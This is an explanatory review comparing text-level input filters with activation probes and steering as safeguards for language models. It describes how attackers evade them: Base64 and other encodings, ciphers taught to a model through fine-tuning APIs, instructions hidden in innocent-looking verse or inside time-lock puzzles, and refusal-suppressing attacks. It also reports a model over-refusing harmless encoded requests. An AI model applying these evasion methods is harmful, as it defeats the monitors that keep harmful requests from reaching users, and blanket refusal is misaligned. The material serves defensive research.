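# Do latent-space interventions resist evasion better than text-level input filters?

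## Text filters, latent-space interventions and what it means to evade them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Because this training fails often enough to matter, they also add separate safeguards. One kind is the text-level input filter, which is any check that uses only the text of the prompt, whether it is a list of forbidden words or a second language model. The other kind, the latent-space intervention, works on activations, the long vectors of numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. It either reads the activations to judge whether the request is harmful or changes them to alter what the model does next.

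Researchers disagree about whether text filters or latent-space interventions are harder to evade. Many expect latent-space interventions to be harder, because a user can reword or encode a request at will, but the model still has to interpret it before it can help. Others reply that a detector trained on activations is also a classifier that relies on superficial patterns, and that an attacker can search for inputs that fool it. A third view is that developers should use both. To follow the dispute, readers need to know where each safeguard acts and what "evade" means.

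### One prompt, from the user to the answer

Suppose a user types "How can I read my neighbour's email without her finding out?" A text filter acts on this string of characters before the main model processes it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls such filters pre-model guards and lists saved computation among their benefits, since the main model never runs on a blocked prompt.

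If the prompt passes the input filter, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A detector can read the vectors at a chosen layer, or a steering method can alter them there. The model produces the first token of its answer only after the last layer, and it runs through the layers again for each later token. An output filter may then check the answer, often together with the prompt.

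*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that most production deployments now use guards on both inputs and outputs. It explains that input guards are not enough because some requests look acceptable in isolation and turn harmful only once the model starts answering. The same guard can pass a prompt by itself but flag it when the response is included. This report compares input filters with interventions inside the model, but the model's answer still matters because an attack fails if it never produces a harmful one.

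### Four kinds of text filter

The weakest text filter is a list of words or patterns. A sensible list would let through the question about the neighbour's email, which contains no forbidden word, but would block the harmless programming question "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, takes the programming question from XSTest, a test set that pairs safe and unsafe prompts sharing the same alarming words. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that a set of rules written in Yara, a pattern-matching language, caught only about a quarter of malicious prompts.

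The next type of filter is the small encoder classifier, a compact language model that labels a text instead of replying to it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a widely available example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It handles 512 tokens at a time and labels each input "benign" or "malicious". The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override the instructions a model has received, whether or not the request is harmful. The classifier should therefore label the plain question about the neighbour's email "benign". Other small encoders are meant to detect harmful content. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion.

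A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to label text as harmful or safe. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared a method that reads activations with these two guards and two others, all of which received only the raw text. Like smaller classifiers, most guard models learn from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. The models released with that post take a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text violates it, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform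 better.

The prompted classifier, at the top of the scale, is a general language model that receives the user's input inside a fixed prompt and classifies it as harmful or not. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight alternative prompts and saw no significant gain over the first. Checking every request with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service, and it also adds delay. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured about seven seconds and one US cent per sample for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, against 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard.

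The ranking is approximate, since a well-trained guard model can beat a prompted classifier on material similar to its training data. Still, how much a comparison proves depends on which text filter it uses. Tsatsos compared his activation-based detectors with a classifier that counts words or short runs of characters. Beating that baseline shows that a detector uses more than spelling and vocabulary, but not whether it would beat a guard model, let alone o3.

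### Activations, probes and steering

Inside the model, every token has its own vector at every layer. In the four model families that Tsatsos studied, each vector held between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector the name residual stream, because each layer adds its result to what is already there instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum. With layer normalisation left out for simplicity, the vector after layer L is

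h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token itself. The attention part of each layer mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (a small network that works on one token at a time) mostly transforms it. By the middle of the model, the vector at the end of the prompt can therefore hold information from all the words before it. No single word in the question about the neighbour's email is suspicious. The combination is, and the combination is what a vector in the residual stream may carry.

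Much work on activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of several thousand dimensions. If so, projecting the vector onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite representations that do not fit it.

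A linear probe, the simplest detector of this type, is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. It computes

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The offset b is a single number, and the sigmoid function maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Training determines the values of w and b.

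In a model whose vectors have only three numbers, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, a prompt that produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 1) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. Another prompt, with h = (0.2, 1, 0.4), gets 0.4 − 1 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.4 and a score of about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second. Changing the first vector to (2.5, 2.5, 1) is a large move, but the total is still 2 because the change in the first entry adds 2 and the change in the second subtracts 2. As Tsatsos notes, a linear probe detects only movement along w. A disguise that shifts the activations in other directions doesn't change the score, but one that happens to shift them against w can bring the score below the threshold even if little else changes.

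Practical probes differ in which layer's activations they use and how they handle prompts with many tokens. Tsatsos averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens, but longer inputs need more elaborate designs. The choice of layer greatly affects accuracy. The probes in *NeuroBreak* (2025), trained on 3,600 prompts, were 76% accurate in the shallow layers and reached 93% in the later ones, which is consistent with the idea that meaning builds up along the residual stream. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations.

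Tsatsos's text-only baseline was the same kind of classifier as his probe, but it used text counts instead of activations. Any advantage a linear probe has over such a filter must therefore come from the model's activations.

Activation steering changes the activations instead of scoring them, by adding or subtracting a fixed direction while the model runs. Always-on steering does this for every input, or for every token from a given source. Gated steering does it only when a test on the activations detects a certain kind of input. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced such a test because steering towards refusal without one made models refuse every instruction. Later gates are finer, such as the one in *GAPS* (2026), which gates each component of the vector separately. A gate is itself a detector, so an attacker can try to evade it as they would a probe,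 whereas always-on steering has no detector to evade.

### What counts as evasion

Evading a safeguard means getting past it and still obtaining the harmful behaviour in useful form. If a user disguises the question about the neighbour's email so thoroughly that the model takes it for a question about shared mailboxes, the prompt gets past the filter but the user obtains nothing harmful, so this doesn't count as evasion.

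Xin and colleagues write the path from prompt to answer as Filter(LLM(Filter(prompt))). They count an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and another language model judges that the answer serves the harmful goal. Their results show why both conditions are needed. With no filter, one attack obtained harmful answers from the open model Mistral-7B 99% of the time, but five of the six filters they tested caught every attempt, at either the prompt or the answer. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of another attack's prompts got past OpenAI's moderation service on both input and output, but none produced a harmful answer.

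How useful an answer must be for an evasion to count as successful is a matter of convention. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, grades each answer against a list of criteria and calls it harmful if it meets at least half as many as an unguarded model's answer. The standard matters because disguising a question can make the model's answer worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, when they were in plain form, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. The loss varies a good deal between disguises, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that harm performance less.

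Kramár and colleagues guard against a related mistake. They had a model rewrite harmful prompts to test their detectors. Some rewrites could have been harmless, and a detector would have been right to pass those, so they used an automatic grader to confirm that the response was still harmful.

Steering may not flag anything, so the natural measure of evasion is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour with the defence in place. The same measure works for filters and probes if the experimenter runs the model and grades its answers. Many studies of detectors report only the share of harmful prompts that went undetected, which overstates evasion when some of those prompts would have failed anyway.

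Attack inputs can be paraphrased, encoded or optimised. A paraphrase restates a request in other words. An encoding converts it to another form, such as Base64, which turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) lists Base64 among the methods that hide harmful intent from filters. A program makes an optimised input by repeatedly adjusting the text until it gets the result the attacker wants, and the text may look like nonsense to a human reader. The usual argument for latent-space methods concerns paraphrase and encoding, which change the text but keep its meaning. It applies much less to optimised inputs, because the program can target the activations directly.

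A static attack is built without reference to the defence being tested, while an adaptive attack is adjusted to that defence. Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues ran were static with respect to the filters, because they were designed to defeat the model's own training. The high detection rates in that study are therefore good evidence about attacks already in circulation, but weak evidence about someone who knows the filter is there. Kramár and colleagues call one of their test sets "Adaptive Red Teaming" (red teaming is attacking a system in order to test it), but it is closer to a static test. Their first version used repeated feedback, but they settled on a single rewrite of each prompt after finding that the more elaborate method was not significantly better. Cunningham and colleagues paid human testers to break their system, and the testers could try again after each failure,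 which is closer to an adaptive attack.

How far an attacker can adapt depends on access. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model and the defence, including their parameters, and compute which change to the input would lower a detector's score. An attacker with black-box access sees only the responses and has to learn by trial and error. Commercial chatbots normally allow only black-box access, but anyone can download published filters such as Llama Guard or Prompt Guard and study them in private before approaching a service that uses them. Studying a probe in the same way would require its weights and the activations of the model it reads. A probe on a closed model is therefore partly protected by secrecy alone, so a fair test of the two approaches has to give the attacker equal access to both.

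### Catches, misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a detector catches, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the detector flags an input. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually the false positive rate. For one detector in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, a different threshold raised recall from 0.638 to 0.868 but produced slightly more false positives.

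Xin and colleagues measured both rates on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, none of them disguised:

| Filter | Kind | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | small encoder classifier | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI moderation service | trained classifier | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | guard model | 96% | 6% |
| o3 | prompted classifier | 99% | 14% |

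Prompt Guard had the highest recall because it flagged every prompt. o3 caught slightly more harmful prompts than Llama Guard but also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Its higher recall might reflect better separation of harmful from harmless prompts, or just a lower threshold for flagging. Comparing the two detectors' recall at thresholds that give them the same false positive rate would distinguish these explanations.

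AUC, a common summary score, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no service could tolerate, so a small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in detection at a usable threshold. The model card for Prompt Guard 2 gives the first version an AUC of 0.987 and the larger new version 0.998. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%.

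Comparisons must also use the same harmless prompts, because a false positive rate depends heavily on which prompts are tested. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier with the same settings throughout, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions chosen for their resemblance to attacks.

Low false positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 harmful prompts but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false. At the 6% false positive rate that Xin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, there would be about 60,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because ordinary traffic contains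 fewer borderline topics than their test set.

Developers who run these systems at scale therefore set them to flag very little traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their early comparisons so that each system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and their final system flagged 0.05% of prompts in Anthropic's live traffic. A service can tolerate more alarms if a flag only sends the prompt on to a slower and better check. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and twenty-five times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question that resembled an attack.

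## The case for latent space: activations show what the model has decoded

A model has to recover the meaning of an enciphered request before it can give a useful answer. It computes that answer from its activations, so the meaning must be represented somewhere in them. A probe can therefore use the model's own decoding, whereas a text filter has to decode the request itself, usually with a much smaller network.

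Few would dispute that the activations carry the input's meaning, but a probe may not be able to detect it. If the input is in cipher, the activations may represent its meaning differently than they did for the plain text the probe was trained on, or the meaning may appear only after the probe has read them.

Translation is an easy case to check because it changes every word but keeps the meaning. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports on a probe that tries to identify a prompt's language at each layer of a multilingual model. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11 and returned to 96% by layer 18, where guessing would score 17%. The middle layers seem to discard much of the difference between languages, and they also contain a signal for harm that the languages share. That signal is weak, though. At the best layer, harmful prompts scored on average 0.95 standard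 deviations above harmless ones, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.75 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless prompts separate most clearly in English and less well elsewhere, so even translation makes a probe somewhat less effective.

### A theorem about prompt filters

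Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists.

Their setting has a model that its operator does not trust and a simple source that produces a great variety of innocent prompts. Whoever trains the filter may query the model freely during training. Once in use, the filter has no access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also let through nearly all the innocent prompts, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

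Under these conditions, for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful output and that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The malicious source needs about as much computing time as the innocent one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The maker of such a puzzle can set it quickly, but anyone else can solve it only through a long computation whose steps cannot run in parallel. The version that Ball and colleagues use asks for

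f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number, t fixes the number of steps, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who does not know that 77 is 7 × 11 has to square ten times, keeping the remainder each time: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The maker knows the factors and can first replace the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2^4 = 16, after two squarings instead of ten. With a large t and primes hundreds of digits long, the difference becomes enormous. A quantum computer could break this version, but Ball and colleagues point to other constructions that may withstand one.

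In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the answer to the puzzle as the key. The encrypted message looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a prompt generator makes between words. The resulting prompt looks like any other innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted message from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot detect the hidden instruction.

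The theorem applies only when the filter has less computing time than the model, because a filter that can run as long as the model can also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues consider this gap realistic. They argue that an operator with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would have to align an untrusted filter too. Real services have more options than this suggests, since a provider can use a second copy of its model as a prompted classifier, at least for doubtful prompts.

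The theorem also doesn't show that any existing model resembles the one in the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on contracts run on the Ethereum blockchain, which cost more than 60 million US dollars. If a malicious prompt passes the input filter, an output filter can still block the model's answer. Ball and colleagues have a companion theorem about output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

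They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. This counts against fast text filters but is not evidence that probes work. The model in the proof could represent the decrypted instruction in a form that no linear probe can read. It might also decrypt the instruction too late for a probe that reads only the prompt, because a transformer does a limited number of sequential steps for each token and would have to work through a long puzzle in writing, over many tokens.

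Two other theorems in the paper allow the filter as much computing time as the model, but they require the model to hold a secret key. In one of them, the model shares the key with the attacker. Ball and colleagues accept that such cooperation may be uncommon today. But fine-tuning services make something like it possible, because a customer can use them to teach a model a private cipher.

### A cipher that the customer teaches the model

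Companies that sell access to a language model often let customers fine-tune a copy on their own examples. A malicious customer can use harmless-looking training data to teach the copy a cipher, then send it harmful requests that the provider's filters cannot read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark, Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness (CIFR), that tests whether a monitor can catch such requests without getting in the way of honest customers.

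The experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, because smaller models reasoned too poorly in cipher. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies on seven ciphers and on ordinary customer tasks, such as answering general questions or predicting what a protein does. Five of the ciphers replace letters with other symbols, so the text looks like gibberish. The other two, Startspeak and Endspeak, hide the message in lines of ordinary-looking verse. They also tried two stronger ciphers, including a simple version of RSA encryption, but dropped both because the model could not produce harmful answers in them. The ciphers in CIFR are thus much weaker than the encryption in the theorem, though Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn harder ones.

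They compared four monitors:

- OpenAI's moderation service, a trained text classifier.
- A prompted classifier, which was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from October 2024. Its instructions told it to look for coded messages and to mark anything doubtful as unsafe.
- The fine-tuned copy itself, with similar instructions. It knows the cipher, but the customer who trained it could also have trained it to give false verdicts.
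- A linear probe on the activations of the prompt's last token at layer 32.

The probe was a single classifier that Youstra and colleagues trained on activations from many fine-tuned copies together. Its training data covered four of the ciphers, and they held back the other three for testing. Two of the held-out ciphers resemble ones in the training data, while the third, Keyed Polybius, belongs to a family that the probe had not met. All the enciphered requests were harmful, so the accuracy figures for them are also recall:

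| Cipher | In the probe's training data? | Probe | Claude, prompted | Fine-tuned copy | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Walnut50 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Walnut51 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Startspeak | yes | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 0.000 |
| Walnut52 | no | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Endspeak | no | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.002 |
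| Keyed Polybius | no | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The moderation service caught almost nothing, while the probe caught at least 96.8% of requests in every cipher. On copies of the model that had learned no cipher, the probe distinguished ordinary customer questions from harmful requests in plain English with at least 99.6% accuracy. Claude's lowest accuracy on the same material was 83%.

On enciphered requests, however, the probe beat Claude only in Startspeak and Endspeak. Claude caught every request in the other five ciphers, including those in Walnut52 and Keyed Polybius that the probe missed. Claude had instructions to reject encoded messages, and it could recognize gibberish as encoded without decoding it. Startspeak and Endspeak hide the request in readable verse, so Claude had to notice the hidden message. It missed more than half of the requests in Startspeak and about a fifth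 of those in Endspeak.

Even on these two ciphers, the comparison was uneven because the probe had trained on Startspeak, which works much like Endspeak, while Claude had only a general prompt with a few examples. Youstra and colleagues argue that Claude had an advantage because its prompt included a warning about ciphers. But they did not train a text classifier on the probe's enciphered examples, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead came from the activations rather than the training.

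### Does the probe detect harm or encipherment?

CIFR contains no harmless requests in cipher, because Youstra and colleagues chose not to define harmless use of a cipher-trained copy. A probe that flagged harmful requests in plain English and every request in cipher would therefore have scored as well as one that detected harm in both.

Youstra and colleagues believe that their probe learned a representation of harm that does not depend on the cipher, based on an experiment that added cipher families to the training data one at a time. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers. Adding the first cipher family improved it greatly, and each further family brought a smaller improvement. This fits their explanation, but the probe could also have learned from the first family to treat ciphers as harmful. Its success on Keyed Polybius does little to show which explanation is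 right, because Keyed Polybius is another substitution cipher, like ASCII and the Walnut series. The failure of the probe trained on plain text also weakens the decoding argument. These models could read the ciphers, so if harm looked the same in the activations however the user had written it, training on plain text should have been enough.

The same ambiguity affects what they found about the number of harm directions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had shown that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. Youstra and colleagues looked for a counterpart for harm. They trained a probe, kept only what the probe had not accounted for in the activations, trained another probe on that remainder, and went on in this way for 500 directions. The standard way to remove a direction w from an activation vector h is

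h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

which leaves a vector with no component along w, so that a second probe cannot reuse the first one's evidence. Each of the first 100 directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and the signal fell to chance only after about 300.

If these are all directions of harm, a single probe captures only a small part of what the model represents and, as Youstra and colleagues warn, may miss harm along the others. A defender would also have many directions to choose from. But enciphered text differs from plain text in many ways, so a probe that detected encipherment rather than harm could plausibly find 100 directions too.

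Youstra and colleagues also steered the model along some of the directions to see whether they affect its behaviour. Their main examples use one harmless question and one harmful one. Steering made no meaningful difference to the answer to the harmless question. With the harmful question, strong steering along the first direction made the model comply, whether they added or subtracted the direction. Adding and subtracting a direction that measured harm should have opposite effects, so the result looks more like a general disturbance of the model.

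Harmless prompts in the same ciphers would help to settle the question. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models harmful and harmless requests on matching themes, both in plain text and under an encoding. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Under the encoding it refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have rated Llama as very safe, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Under the same encoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. Llama's refusals of harmless requests came mostly from the short introduction that tests of this kind put before the encoded request. When the introduction came before a plain-text request instead, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless ones.

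Zhang and colleagues ran into similar trouble when they tried to read content from activations. They fitted linear probes on plain text and applied them to 15 encodings. By an ordinary significance test, the probes detected a signal in 14. They then measured the probes' apparent performance on encodings that the model demonstrably could not decode, where any signal must come from something other than meaning. Only two encodings gave a result above that level. Prompt length was one possible source of false signals, since length alone distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.654. Zhang and colleagues also withdrew one of their results after discovering that they had trained and tested the probe on the same requests, and that it was recognising individual requests instead of harm.

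Youstra and colleagues guarded against this last error by keeping test prompts out of the training data. They did not report a baseline from ciphers the model could not read. They also ran no adaptive attacks, so the figures apply to customers who can hide a request from a text filter but do not try to fool the probe.

### Detection depends on decoding

A more direct test of the decoding argument keeps the probe and the ciphers the same and changes only the model's ability to read them. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, ran this test with Llama 3.1 8B and five ciphers. They trained the probe on activations from the original model, which could not read the ciphers, and its AUC on enciphered text was about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to decode the ciphers, the probe reached an AUC of up to 0.9885 without retraining,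 close to its 0.999 on plain text. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) likewise found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on models that could not decode the text (AUC 0.27 to 0.46) but detected the harmful material in models that could (0.97 to 0.99). However, the harmful examples in that test were biology questions and the harmless ones were general questions.

The cipher alone cannot easily explain such a change, because the text was enciphered both before and after the fine-tuning. The probe must be picking up something the model gained by learning to read the cipher. That may be the topic of a request more than its harmfulness. The difference matters because *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes that separate broad kinds of risk well can still block legitimate requests on the same topic. He and colleagues also designed their probe to score a whole exchange, including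 the model's answer as it appears, so its success doesn't prove that the prompt's activations would have been enough.

These findings are in tension with CIFR, where a probe trained on plain text did poorly on models that could read the ciphers. Differences between the probes may explain this. CIFR's probe used a single token at a single layer, while He and colleagues combined activations from all layers and looked for evidence across many tokens. CIFR also reports accuracy at a threshold, while He and colleagues report AUC. Suppose a probe gives harmful prompts a score of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1 in plain text, and encipherment lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.05. The AUC is still perfect because every harmful prompt still outscores every harmless one, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses all the harmful prompts. A provider that does not know its customer's cipher has no enciphered examples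 from which to choose a better threshold, so a high AUC may overstate how well the probe would work in use.

The dependence on decoding otherwise helps a defender, because a probe can safely miss a request that the model cannot read. Detecting a harmful request may even require less understanding than answering it. Youstra and colleagues judged Llama 3.1 8B too weak at reasoning in cipher for the attacks they studied, but He and colleagues detected harmful content in cipher in the same model after fine-tuning.

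### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A probe can be useful even when a model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, because the model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the models studied, the representation of harmfulness is distinct from the one that leads to refusal, and some attacks suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal largely in place.

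A chat system adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text, and the model reads these before it starts to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last formatting token reflected whether the model would refuse it. They could distinguish the two by looking at the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. Activations for accepted harmful instructions were close to those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but close to those for accepted harmless instructions at the last formatting token.

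The distance between groups of activations is not enough to show that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues point out that probing reveals what one can decode from a representation, which the model may not use. Zhao and colleagues therefore steered models along a harmfulness direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones. Adding this direction to a harmless instruction made models refuse it, but so did adding the refusal direction. To distinguish the two directions, they followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless instruction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

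A commenter on the team's LessWrong forum post about the paper objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the test might cast doubt on whether the refusal direction produces refusal. The team replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making words typical of a refusal more likely. The objection does not affect the evidence for a harmfulness direction, which rests on the change to "Certainly".

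Other work supports the separation between harm detection and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that the harm signal in a multilingual model was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. This could explain why a model may detect harm equally in several languages but refuse more often in some than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title about languages with little training data.

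Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the group of activations it falls into. They compared it with the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that had already overcome the models' own refusal training, and they describe it as comparable or better overall. The largest difference they highlight is on prompts that use persuasion. With the model Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning taught models to accept harmful instructions, which is encouraging for a provider in the position CIFR describes.

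Persuasion prompts are in ordinary language, however, so Llama Guard probably didn't score low because it couldn't decode them. It may have learned too narrow a concept of a harmful request, or its threshold may have been too high for these prompts. In either case, a better text classifier could close some of the gap. The accuracy figures also don't show how the two detectors would compare at the same false positive rate.

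Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a probe trained on one kind of harm may miss another. They claim only that some attacks leave the harm signal intact. *HARC* (2026) examined three attacks and found a different pattern in each. One suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Another pushed the harm signal below zero even though it activated the refusal signal. The third suppressed both, and its prompts produced activations much like those of harmless prompts. A probe that reads only the prompt would probably catch the first attack and miss the other two.

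The signal returned once the model began to answer. For the first two attacks, the activations then resembled those of ordinary harmful text. For the third, they reached a moderate level, clearly distinct from that of harmless text. According to *HARC*, the signal returns too late for the model to change course by itself. A separate monitor could still stop the answer, but it would have to keep reading activations after the prompt ends.

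## The case for text filters: probes also learn surface cues, and strong readers exist

Researchers train a probe to detect harm by looking for weights that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, weights that respond to questions will separate the two sets as well as weights that respond to harm. Activations encode a prompt's phrasing, format and vocabulary as well as its meaning, so a probe can pick up surface cues just as a text classifier can. Sceptics of latent-space methods think this happens often, and that probes therefore protect against rewording less well than their accuracy suggests.

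They also argue that a prompted text classifier can be as capable as the model it protects. The theorem that rules out fast prompt filters does not apply to a classifier that capable, and in CIFR a prompted Claude model caught every request in five of the seven ciphers.

### Accurate on familiar prompts, lost on new ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes read the last-layer activations of the prompt's last token. Each was a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest members of both.

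The researchers first combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and held back a fifth of the total for testing. Accuracy was above 98% in every combination. They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with one of two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTails, and tested them on three collections the probes had not met. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. Dolly contains only harmless instructions. The table shows both results for Llama 3.1 70B and, in the last row, the probe with the highest recall of all fourteen:

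| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |

The probe in the first row caught one HarmBench request in 200 but flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless prompt as a harmful one. A badly placed threshold could explain the low recall but would not normally make the probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. The probe may simply have learned to tell questions from commands.

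The choice of layer made little difference. Wang and colleagues trained probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models, and recall on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46%.

They also asked how well a method with no access to meaning would do on the familiar data. Their choice was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts. It scores a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words:

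score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

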